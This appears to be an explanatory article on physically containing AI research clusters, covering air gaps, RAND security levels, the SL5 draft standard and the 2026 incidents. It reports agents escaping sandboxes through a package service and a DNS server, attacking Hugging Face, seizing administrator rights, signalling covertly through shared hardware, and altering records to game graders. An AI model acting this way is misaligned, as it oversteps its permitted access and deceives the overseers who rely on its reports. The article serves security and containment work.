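# Physical containment of AI research clusters: air gaps, one-way data transfer, hardware disposal and proportionate use

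## What physical containment is and which dangers it addresses

Physical containment in computing means using hardware and procedures, not software alone, to keep a risky system apart from other networks. Engineers leave out the cable that would join two networks or install a device that lets data move in only one direction, and staff wipe or destroy storage drives before removing them from the building. The phrase comes from biosafety, where it covers the cabinets, sealed rooms and working rules that keep microbes inside a laboratory. Physical containment became a pressing subject for AI companies in July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of a software-restricted test environment and compromised four outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as Alspach reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*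 (程, 2026) reports that similar cases came to light that summer at Anthropic and Meta and in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

### The cluster and its boundary

An AI research cluster is a large group of computers that an organisation uses to train and experiment with AI models. The computers contain specialised AI chips and are joined by a fast internal network. The most valuable thing on the cluster is usually a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The US research organisation RAND focuses on protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report on which most later work in this field builds. RAND puts the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, in the range of terabytes.

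RAND distinguishes five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at another organisation's site. A research cluster covers the first three. The distinction matters for physical containment because a model that answers customers online has to be connected to them, while a model under study does not, at least in principle.

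A lot of data crosses the boundary of a research cluster every day. Software packages come in because AI researchers build on code libraries that other people write and update. Training data, test questions and configuration files come in too. Staff log in from offices that may be in another city. Results and logs (the running records of what each machine did) go out, and companies with several sites also send data between them. Most of these flows are routine and necessary, and each is a possible way in for an attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most secure kind of cluster, calls for staff to screen training datasets, evaluation data, prompts, code and configuration files for hidden attacks.

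The boundary can also lie outside the data centre, because isolating a cluster does not protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

### From an open network to an air gap

The common ways of separating a computer from the rest of the world can be roughly ranked by how much has to go wrong before data crosses without permission.

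On an open network, any machine inside can contact any machine outside. A firewall, which is a device or program at the network's edge, checks each connection against a set of rules and blocks any that the rules do not allow. Because the cable is still connected, one careless rule is enough to let traffic through.

A sandbox restricts the program itself instead of the network's edge. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes a controlled environment in which a program can reach only authorised resources. For an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, that typically means a limited view of the file system, a short list of permitted web addresses and no passwords. A virtual machine goes further by simulating a whole computer with its own operating system, on physical hardware shared with other virtual machines. Both depend on the isolating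 software having no exploitable flaw and on every action passing through it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an agent system called IronClaw that does not fully meet the second condition. It sandboxes tools that the agent calls directly, but not tools that the agent reaches through a separate tool server.

NIST's *Data Diode* defines a data diode as a network device that lets data travel in only one direction. The hardware has no return path, so even a clever program cannot send data back through it. Data still flows automatically in the permitted direction.

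An air gap is the strictest form of physical containment. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) requires that the systems have no physical connection and that any data passing between them is moved manually, under human control, as when a person carries a disk from one computer to another. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* makes clear that a wireless link breaks the gap just as a cable does. Under Shirey's definition, a network behind a data diode is not air-gapped, because a cable remains and the transfer is automatic. An air-gapped cluster can still exchange a lot of data with outside systems, provided people control the transfers and carry them out by hand.

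Several of these words have other uses that cause confusion. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that AI researchers also use "sandbox" for simulators, virtual copies of real machinery and trials under a regulator's supervision, none of which need confine anything. "Air-gapped AI" often means an AI system that an organisation runs on its own isolated network to keep its data away from cloud companies, as in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT. Nobody using the term this way supposes that the model will try to leave. "Offline" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments for training and evaluation, yet when the company set its AI systems to attack those environments, they found new paths to the internet. Some route must have existed, so "offline" seems to mean that the model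 was not supposed to reach the internet, rather than that there was an air gap in Shirey's sense.

### Three dangers

Companies isolate clusters for reasons that favor somewhat different measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades companies' safety policies, uses "containment" for both controlling who can access a model and confining a model that acts on its own. A third problem, data left on discarded equipment, gets little attention in the AI literature.

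The first danger is theft and sabotage by outsiders. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy cost a fraction of a cent per thousand words or so. A thief can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart noted, and use the model without anyone watching. RAND counted 38 ways of obtaining a model's weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and only some involve a network connection. An air gap does little against a bribed employee. It also doesn't protect research ideas very well, because weights are bulky but an important algorithm may take up only a few lines of code, which an engineer can memorize.

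Sabotage reaches an isolated cluster through the data it has to import. An attacker who plants harmful examples in a public dataset does not have to break in, because the victim's staff will download the file and carry it across the air gap. Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as rivals catch up, since a competitor with an equally good model gains little from stealing another and might gain a lot from slowing its rival's research.

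A model that acts on outside systems poses a different problem because it already runs code inside the cluster, and it may be the program the researchers are studying. Thiergart recommends treating such models as a new kind of insider threat. She and her colleagues on the draft standard say that defences against hostile states overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of its developers. Their first version included no measures specific to misaligned models.

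Measures against weight theft also help when a model tries to copy out its own weights, but they are much weaker against other kinds of action by the model. Suppose a company limits all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. A terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave, but a 500-byte request, enough to try a password on somebody else's website, would take four milliseconds.

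Data left on discarded hardware is a simpler problem. When failed or ageing drives are removed, any weights, training data or passwords still on them leave the site too, however well the network is isolated. The remedy is sanitisation, which the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* describes as a process to remove information. RAND's summaries of its recommended measures include careful disposal of printed materials but have no separate entry for retired drives, which suggests that the subject has had little attention in AI security.

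RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. The table shows which of the three dangers each main measure addresses.

| Measure | Outsiders steal or sabotage a model | A model acts on outside systems | Data remains on discarded hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Blocks connections that the rules forbid | Same, but the model can probe it from inside | No effect |
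| Sandbox or virtual machine | Limits the damage from poisoned code | Main software barrier | No effect |
| Data diode, inward only | Stops copying over that link; lets poisoned data in | Stops requests over that link | No effect |
| Cap on outgoing data | Makes copying weights very slow | Lets short messages through | No effect |
| Air gap | Closes network routes; leaves insiders, break-ins and poisoned files | Closes network routes; leaves whatever people carry out | No effect |
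| Guards, locks and staff vetting | Main defence against insiders and break-ins | Little effect | Reduces unrecorded removal of drives |
| Sanitisation or destruction | Removes one source of copies | No effect | Main defence |

### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND's report also supplied the scale on which people in the field now grade protection. It runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level takes its definition from the attacker that it should stop:

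- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, the sort that a top state can run more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

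Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND first asks for physical separation at SL4, which requires isolated storage of weights and hardware limits on the output rate. SL5 adds a completely isolated network, with an exception for weights in production use. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". A year later Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

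RAND interviewed about thirty experts, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states if they were determined to get in. The scale also grades only protection against theft of weights. RAND left out sabotage of the model and did not assess what a model might do on its own, so a high level is at best indirect evidence that a cluster can contain a model.

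### Early proposals for containing AI

Writers on AI discussed confining powerful systems, an idea they called "boxing", long before such systems existed. Much of the early discussion was pessimistic. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) recounts the main episodes. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge held that "confinement is intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran the "AI-box experiment", a role-play in which one person plays the confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. It suggested that the human guard is a weak point. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might control and use an AI that only answers questions. Yampolskiy proposed restricting the AI's output further, to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, so that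 it could not say enough to manipulate anyone.

These proposals assumed a superintelligence and accepted almost any burden to contain it. Babcock and colleagues thought working researchers would refuse such burdens, particularly when racing competitors. They therefore classed containment as light, medium or heavy by how much it burdened research. Firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines counted as light, specialised hardware as medium, and putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible as heavy.

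They also sorted the available mechanisms into five categories: physical isolation, programming languages that restrict what code can do, sandboxes enforced by the operating system, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor instruction by instruction. They advised combining mechanisms from different categories, because those within a category tend to share weaknesses. They had reason to distrust the software mechanisms, since every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

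Babcock and colleagues considered whether an air gap would be enough and concluded that it leaves the inside of the laboratory unprotected. A model behind one could still falsify its test results, tamper with the monitoring, or hide a copy of itself in the hardware's built-in software and wait. They pictured a cluster whose computers connect to each other but not to the internet, with a trusted supervising program on every machine next to the untrusted AI. They regarded the graphics chips that AI needs as a particular problem, since the software that drives them is complicated and requires deep access to the machine.

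Even so, Babcock and colleagues did not expect containment to last. They described it as a tool for testing systems while researchers work on more durable safety, such as AI that learns what people value or that lets its developers correct it. Thiergart took much the same view in 2025, arguing that nobody can contain a superintelligence indefinitely but that strong containment gains time. Babcock and colleagues did assume that researchers would test a dangerous system under laboratory conditions, where they could disconnect it from the internet. OpenAI announced only in October 2026 that it was ending internet access for its frontier models during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

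## How software isolation failed in 2026 and how it was rebuilt

The sandbox that failed at OpenAI in July 2026 had one deliberate opening. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full capabilities, it ran them without the safety filters that protect its public products and relied on isolation to keep the tests harmless. The models needed software packages for the tasks, so OpenAI let the sandboxes contact a package service on its research network, which it ran using Artifactory from the software company JFrog.

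OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the sandboxes got packages from an internal store so that they didn't have to connect directly to the public internet. But the service that ran the store needed its own internet connection to download the packages, so a bug in it could give a model a way out of the sandbox.

### The escape, April to July

Each agent in OpenAI's runs was a copy of a model working on its own task, and in most runs OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. The earliest sign of trouble is from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the package service. The first known attempt to break out came on 8 May, during training. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but its sandbox blocked Google Drive, which made the task impossible without OpenAI intending it. The agent searched at length for a way round the block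 and tried to reach the internet through the package service, but failed.

On 12 May another agent needed a protein database it did not have, so it left a note on the package service asking whether anyone had the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents did not need to hack the service, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them leave messages.

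By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the message board. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet use around the same time. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

Agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

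Heavy agent traffic brought the package service down late on 4 July. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared login and closed the flaws they knew of. Cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The rebuild had wiped their message board, so they made another by writing messages in folder names. These agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the first internet route were open. The model had presumably learned to look for both, which repairing the package service could not undo.

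On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's direct network controls blocked the connection, but the agent went through the package service instead.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that the datasets it hosts might include the answers to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset. From 11 to 13 July agents used those logins, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets for the live site. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

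Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about odd use of package-service accounts started an investigation, and a day later OpenAI connected the two events. The alert came 54 days after the first internet access. Also on 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters with the help of a flaw in Linux. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that the flaw had been public for weeks and that OpenAI had not patched it.

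### Why the agents kept trying

In the July incident, many copies of a model pooled what they found, and none of them planned the whole operation. Earlier writing on containment had mostly pictured one very intelligent system and one human guard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the copies' behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board.

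Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the answer they needed. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of intrusion did not raise their scores. Some other agents read the message board, called the activity unethical in their written reasoning and declined to join.

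OpenAI has described a similar change in another new model. It wrote that previous models stopped at the limits of a sandbox and went back to the user, while the new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. If that is typical, some older sandboxes may have looked secure mainly because the models inside them stopped early.

The ExploitGym tests also lacked safeguards that OpenAI used elsewhere. When OpenAI reran the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team over a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had refined its monitoring on these same events.

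### Other developers, and a second escape at OpenAI

OpenAI's case was the best documented of the summer, but there were others. According to 程, Anthropic searched its records after the July disclosure and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real website during a test, read information and changed a database. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken 19 unauthorised actions online in ten rounds of testing. Green mentions that Google's Gemini also attacked some websites.

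These short accounts do not distinguish models that broke through a barrier from models that used a connection their testers had left open. Leaving a connection open is a mistake in the test setup that better sandboxing software would not necessarily fix.

OpenAI's second escape came on 20 September. An internal model in training used a badly configured DNS server, not the package service, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. DNS translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the fault as a gap in the filtering of DNS traffic. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that the model used this gap to communicate with an outside chatbot.

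This time, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) noted that the upgrades OpenAI had made after July had not been enough.

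The two OpenAI escapes used different flaws but had the same basic cause. In both, the sandbox blocked direct internet access but left the model in contact with a supporting service that could reach outside. OpenAI's August report had already warned about such indirect paths, so by the September escape the company probably knew what kind of gap to look for but had not yet found them all.

### The rebuilt training environment

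OpenAI's first repairs were broad restrictions. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, required all sandboxes in the research environment to use small virtual machines, and temporarily blocked all their outgoing connections. It cut off the package service and later removed it from that environment. OpenAI also paused frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code.

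OpenAI based its August plan on the assumption that individual parts would fail. Two independent sets of network controls would separate a risky program from the outside, one at the sandbox and another across the whole cluster. OpenAI also set out to stop programs from altering their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials had set up new internet-facing entry points in its cloud environment, potentially exposing part of the internal system to outside traffic.

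**Stored web pages.** Removing the internet from training is difficult because frontier models have to learn to use it. They need practice in searching, operating websites and working with software tools. OpenAI therefore collected and indexed a large number of web pages and let models search and browse the copies. Searches go to an internal index, so no request has to reach the site that published the page.

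Before July, OpenAI already had a service called WebCache, through which some research runs could get internet content under central controls. Despite its name, WebCache could carry live requests, which made it a filtered connection rather than a stored copy. In May, agents used it to send material out, creating a repository on Hugging Face and setting up a small relay program there. The August plan still allowed live fetching for some research, case by case. OpenAI ended live web access for all frontier training only after the September escape, and it means to keep that policy until it has better safeguards. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, as Constantin also reported.

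**Layered virtual machines.** Before the incident, OpenAI ran model-written code in containers, which are software packages that have their own files and settings but share the host computer's kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware. According to The Stack, a technology news site, a program that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel may break out of its container into the host. Google's open-source tool gVisor adds protection by intercepting many of the program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, goes further by giving each sandbox its own kernel, which the processor helps keep separate. An agent that takes complete control of that kernel does not automatically control the host.

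OpenAI now places containers inside microVMs. An agent that escapes its container must then escape the microVM, and it still faces the cluster's network controls.

**Fewer shared services.** The package service was open to the sandboxes by design, so a better virtual machine would not have been enough in July. OpenAI therefore committed to isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact. This may be the most important part of the rebuild, because a service shared by many sandboxes could provide a way out of them or a channel between them.

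**A way to stop runs.** The September failure exposed the lack of a dependable off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research task in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A person or an automatic rule can make that decision. If the system goes down, model output stops too, which is the safer way for it to fail. A faster switch would not have helped in June, because the staff on call let the run continue after an alert that came within a day of the takeover.

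OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the second escape.

### What OpenAI's own agents found

OpenAI then published the results of using its strongest models to red-team the new defences, which means attacking its own systems to find the flaws before others do. The models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which is designed for security work, and an unreleased frontier model. According to 程, they were assigned to reach the real internet, cross internal security boundaries and contact agents in other sandboxes. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration files and documentation. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, which 程 estimates cost tens of millions of yuan.

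The agents succeeded to some degree at all three. They found several ways to combine flaws to escape from a microVM and run code on the host computer. They also found that almost all the supporting services they examined, including those that collect measurements, keep logs and check identities, had flaws or faulty settings that gave limited internet access.

The agents in separate sandboxes communicated without any network link. Two virtual machines on the same computer share physical parts, such as the processor's fast memory. One agent can send a message by varying how quickly that memory responds, and the other can read it by timing the responses. When OpenAI began to monitor this method, the agents switched to signalling through shared storage and through their use of processor time. The only way to close such channels permanently is to give each task its own hardware, which is expensive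 when thousands of tasks run together.

OpenAI sent fixes to the affected open-source projects, including gVisor and the Linux kernel, so other users of that software also benefit. It reported that the agents found no easy escape route that its monitors would miss. It expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

How reassuring this is depends on which models the defences have to contain. The test was hard because the attackers had inside information that a model in training would normally lack. But the environment exists to produce models stronger than today's, and those will be looking for flaws that the present attackers missed. A chart that 程 reproduces shows the number of suspected flaws rising as the agents used more tokens, so a longer search would probably have found more.

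### Why OpenAI did not build an air gap

According to 程, OpenAI acknowledged that complete physical isolation is not currently feasible, because training systems have to keep running and OpenAI needs connections to external services to run and monitor its experiments. Constantin gives the same explanation.

That reason concerns OpenAI's current systems and does not show that nobody could build an isolated training cluster. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research environment used a cloud provider's services to manage the cluster, store passwords and keys, and control permissions. An organisation that rents such services over a network cannot disconnect from the network and keep using them. It could in principle run equivalents on its own machines inside the isolated area and show the results on screens in the same building. That would take time and money, and OpenAI was trying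 to resume training within days, so "not feasible at present" is believable.

The concession also limits how much protection the offline environment gives, because the connections that OpenAI says it cannot remove are the kind in which its red team found flaws almost everywhere. OpenAI has removed the model's ordinary route to the internet and is guarding the service routes as well as it can.

### Can software isolation be enough?

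Green, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, set out to judge between other people's arguments. In his account of the summer, he harshly criticizes OpenAI's security work. He writes that a team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and that the company answered the July crash with a "band-aid". He also thinks the known incidents may be a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites.

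The mistakes that Green lists can support optimism about sandboxing, because they are ordinary failures with ordinary remedies. A company that had patched its kernel, given each agent a separate login and acted on the first warning might have avoided the worst of the July incident. OpenAI had also switched off or left out several of its own safeguards, so the incident was not a good test of what software isolation can do.

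This explanation is incomplete because good basic security practice would have closed only some of the routes. Agents repeatedly used flaws that nobody had reported, including some in a package service that many other companies use, and routine patching can't fix unreported flaws. OpenAI had tested the July sandbox beforehand and believed it was sound, and the September escape came after two months of repairs. Security experts told Alspach in July that ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the models with the strongest hacking skills.

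Defenders of software isolation have a better argument than improved housekeeping, which is that a sandbox does not have to be unbreakable if someone notices a break-out and stops it in time. Each extra barrier slows an agent down and gives monitors another chance to catch it. The September escape partly supports this argument, since the alarm came within 15 minutes and only the last step failed. OpenAI has since built a more reliable switch. Some evidence also suggests that the alarms are hard to disable. In the July tests, models tried to erase or alter records of their actions to deceive automatic graders, but in the attempts OpenAI examined, they never changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw.

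The reply depends heavily on the barriers failing independently. If three barriers each failed once in a hundred attempts, independently of each other, all three would fail together once in a million. But an agent searching for weaknesses does not cause failures at random. Administrator rights on one shared machine may get it past several barriers at once, and a method that works for one agent may work for every other. The July agents had both advantages. In its technical report, OpenAI therefore recommends overlapping controls that do not rely on each other, and warns that agents may attack the controls themselves.

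On the evidence from 2026, software barriers alone have not held frontier models with strong hacking skills. Barriers combined with fast monitoring and a working off switch might hold the current generation, but this combination has been tried only briefly. OpenAI removed live internet access because it did not consider its monitoring, or the state of alignment research, good enough to keep it. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, still presents sandboxes as the way to contain models during research.

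### Which incidents an air gap would have stopped

An air gap would have stopped the harm to outsiders in nearly every case if it had surrounded the whole research environment, not just the individual sandboxes. The package service would have had no internet connection to misuse, because staff would have carried the packages in by hand. The faulty DNS server would have had no outside server to contact.

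| Event | Effect of an air gap on outside harm | What could still happen inside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May: agents post to Hugging Face through WebCache | Prevents it; the run would need stored pages instead | Messages between agents |
| OpenAI, July: intrusion at Hugging Face | Prevents it | Takeover of the package service and a research cluster |
| OpenAI, 20 September: contact with a chatbot | Prevents it | Attempts to find other routes |
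| Anthropic and Meta: access to real systems during tests | Prevents it | Attacks on other systems in the cluster |
| UK AI Security Institute: 19 unauthorised actions online | Prevents them; tests that need the live internet could not run | Attacks on other systems in the cluster |
| OpenAI's red team: virtual machine escapes and hidden signals | None; these took place inside | The same escapes and signals |

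With an air gap, the damage inside OpenAI would have been much the same. Agents could still have built the message board, taken over the package service and gained administrator access on the cluster. Some of what they left behind persisted. On 9 July an agent planted a file in the package service's store under the name of a trusted one, though OpenAI found no sign that any other program had run it. On 19 July a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the same store, and used them to regain administrator rights. An air gap does not remove such material, and staff could unknowingly carry an infected file out by hand.

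Isolation can also make agents more likely to try to get past the inner barriers. The agent in the 8 May incident began looking for a way out because the sandbox had blocked documents that its task required. A stricter boundary makes more tasks impossible in this way, unless staff remove those tasks or supply the missing files. OpenAI has begun training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which would be as important on an air-gapped cluster as on a connected one.

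The physical measure has one clear advantage over the software that failed, which is that an inspector can confirm a connection is absent by tracing the installed cables. Software settings change constantly, so a test done last week may no longer be valid. In July OpenAI wrongly believed that its sandboxes had no route to the internet, and in September the same belief proved wrong again because of a single bad setting on a DNS server.

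## How an air-gapped AI cluster is built and run

Before an inspector can trace the cables, someone must decide which rooms, machines and people belong on the isolated side. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 covers those decisions for an AI company. The SL5 Task Force, which published it, is a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and brings together security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Contributors include the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

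The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to work at SL5 today. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, new security features in AI chips and a vetted workforce. That may still be too slow. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that, on the present course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

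### The attacker and the assets

The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 experts, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use a state's infrastructure and the secret access the state has built up over decades.

The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model for internal research than from selling access to it, so an air gap is more plausible there than at a company that mainly serves customers online.

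Thiergart and colleagues also set out to protect more than RAND did in 2024. Their standard covers the weights of any model above a capability threshold that the company sets, as well as research ideas, software and the data that goes into models. It also covers the text that models produce, which a rival could use to train an imitation. The standard is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

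Version 0.1 is designed to defend against spies, and it confines models mostly as a side effect. It has no measures specific to misaligned AI, but some of its rules would hinder a misaligned model. For example, when the draft explains why racks need shielding, it mentions that an advanced model might send messages by varying the radio emissions of its own hardware.

### An enclave inside an isolated network

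The design has two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any external network and is where the company does research, trains models and uses them internally. The inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves, where every system with direct access to protected weights must run, including systems that train, run or adjust a model or examine its internal workings.

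An enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Staff must test and cryptographically sign each program beforehand, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. In the rest of the SL5 Network, researchers and AI models can try out code that no one has fully reviewed. An experiment designed by a model runs outside the enclave, on a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges.

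This arrangement keeps a model's weights away from where it acts. An agent that broke out of its virtual machine, as OpenAI's did in July, would arrive on a network with no internet connection and no copy of its own weights. To copy itself, it would have to break into the enclave and then move a very large file out over a link with a hardware speed limit. However, the first barrier around the agent may be the same kind of virtual machine that OpenAI's agents escaped in testing.

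The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but they are not air-gapped in Shirey's sense because code, requests and answers cross their boundaries automatically through managed interfaces. The task force has not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

The SL5 Network can include several sites, joined by encrypted links. At each end of a link, the company must install at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The devices must be certified at Level 3 or above of FIPS 140-3, a US government security standard. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies stronger devices, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them.

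A link of this kind arguably does not break the air gap, because it joins two parts of one network, but it weakens the inspector's guarantee. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that connecting several data centres exposes their internal networks to public infrastructure. Once the cable leaves the company's property, the separation depends on the encryption devices working properly. The task force lists as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand the attacker it has in mind.

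To protect the weights, the draft requires each enclave to fit inside one facility and bans network cables that connect one enclave directly to another. If a transfer is too large for the capped link, people have to carry it on encrypted storage devices. This could be a serious problem for companies that train one model across several sites, because those sites exchange updates constantly. The draft's only suggestion, which it calls speculative, is for the sites to train separately and synchronise once a day using disks. It says that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules.

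### Rooms, shielding and staff

The standard's building rules are based on those for SCIFs, the rooms that the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. It divides a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. A building can contain both. Every machine on the SL5 Network and every terminal that staff use to reach the network must be in a Red Zone, even if the terminal is in an office hundreds of miles from the data centre.

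The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and then they must be shielded and impossible to open. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Sensors cover the entrances and the interior. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open and within fifteen if it is in approved containers.

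Working electronics give off faint radio signals and cause small changes in the power supply, and a skilled eavesdropper can reconstruct data from either. The US government calls protection against this TEMPEST. In a Red Zone, it means metal shielding around the room, a filtered power supply and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that process protected models also need their own enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion. The task force is still considering whether a weaker specification would be enough.

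The draft's staffing rules may be harder to work under than its physical security rules. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every terminal is in a Red Zone, an ordinary researcher would need either the top clearance, which the draft describes as a role for custodians of the weights, or a custodian nearby all day. This seems hard to reconcile with the fast experimentation that the outer network is supposed to allow, and a later version will probably have to relax it.

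Repairs raise the same difficulty. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under the SL5 draft, a top-level employee must escort a manufacturer's technician at all times and log everything the technician does.

The plan depends on outsiders for vetting and for chips. A company can ask its employees to fill in a questionnaire modelled on the government's and can interview their references, but it cannot search intelligence files, and the draft says government help may be necessary. The standard also calls for AI chips that protect the weights even from the host computer, by controlling their own memory and decrypting data only inside the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this, and commercial products generally do not claim to resist physical attack. New features take years to design,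 so the draft tells companies to approach chip makers now.

The company's own security chief can certify that the rooms meet the standard, and nobody outside the company has to confirm it. The task force itself asks how much assurance that gives.

### A library, a dataset and a chart

Suppose a researcher wants to test how well a protected model on an air-gapped cluster answers a new public set of chemistry questions. The cluster has neither the questions nor the researcher's preferred plotting library. The SL5 draft specifies most of the checks on material entering the cluster. RAND's report and ordinary practice on isolated networks can fill in some of the remaining steps.

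The researcher starts in a Black Zone, on a computer with an internet connection, and downloads the questions, the library and every package the library depends on. A missing package would mean a second trip, because software on the isolated side cannot download anything. Shakudo, a software vendor, recommends that staff then calculate a checksum for each file and verify the publisher's digital signature if there is one. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. A matching checksum shows that the file was not altered on the way, but not that it was safe to begin with.

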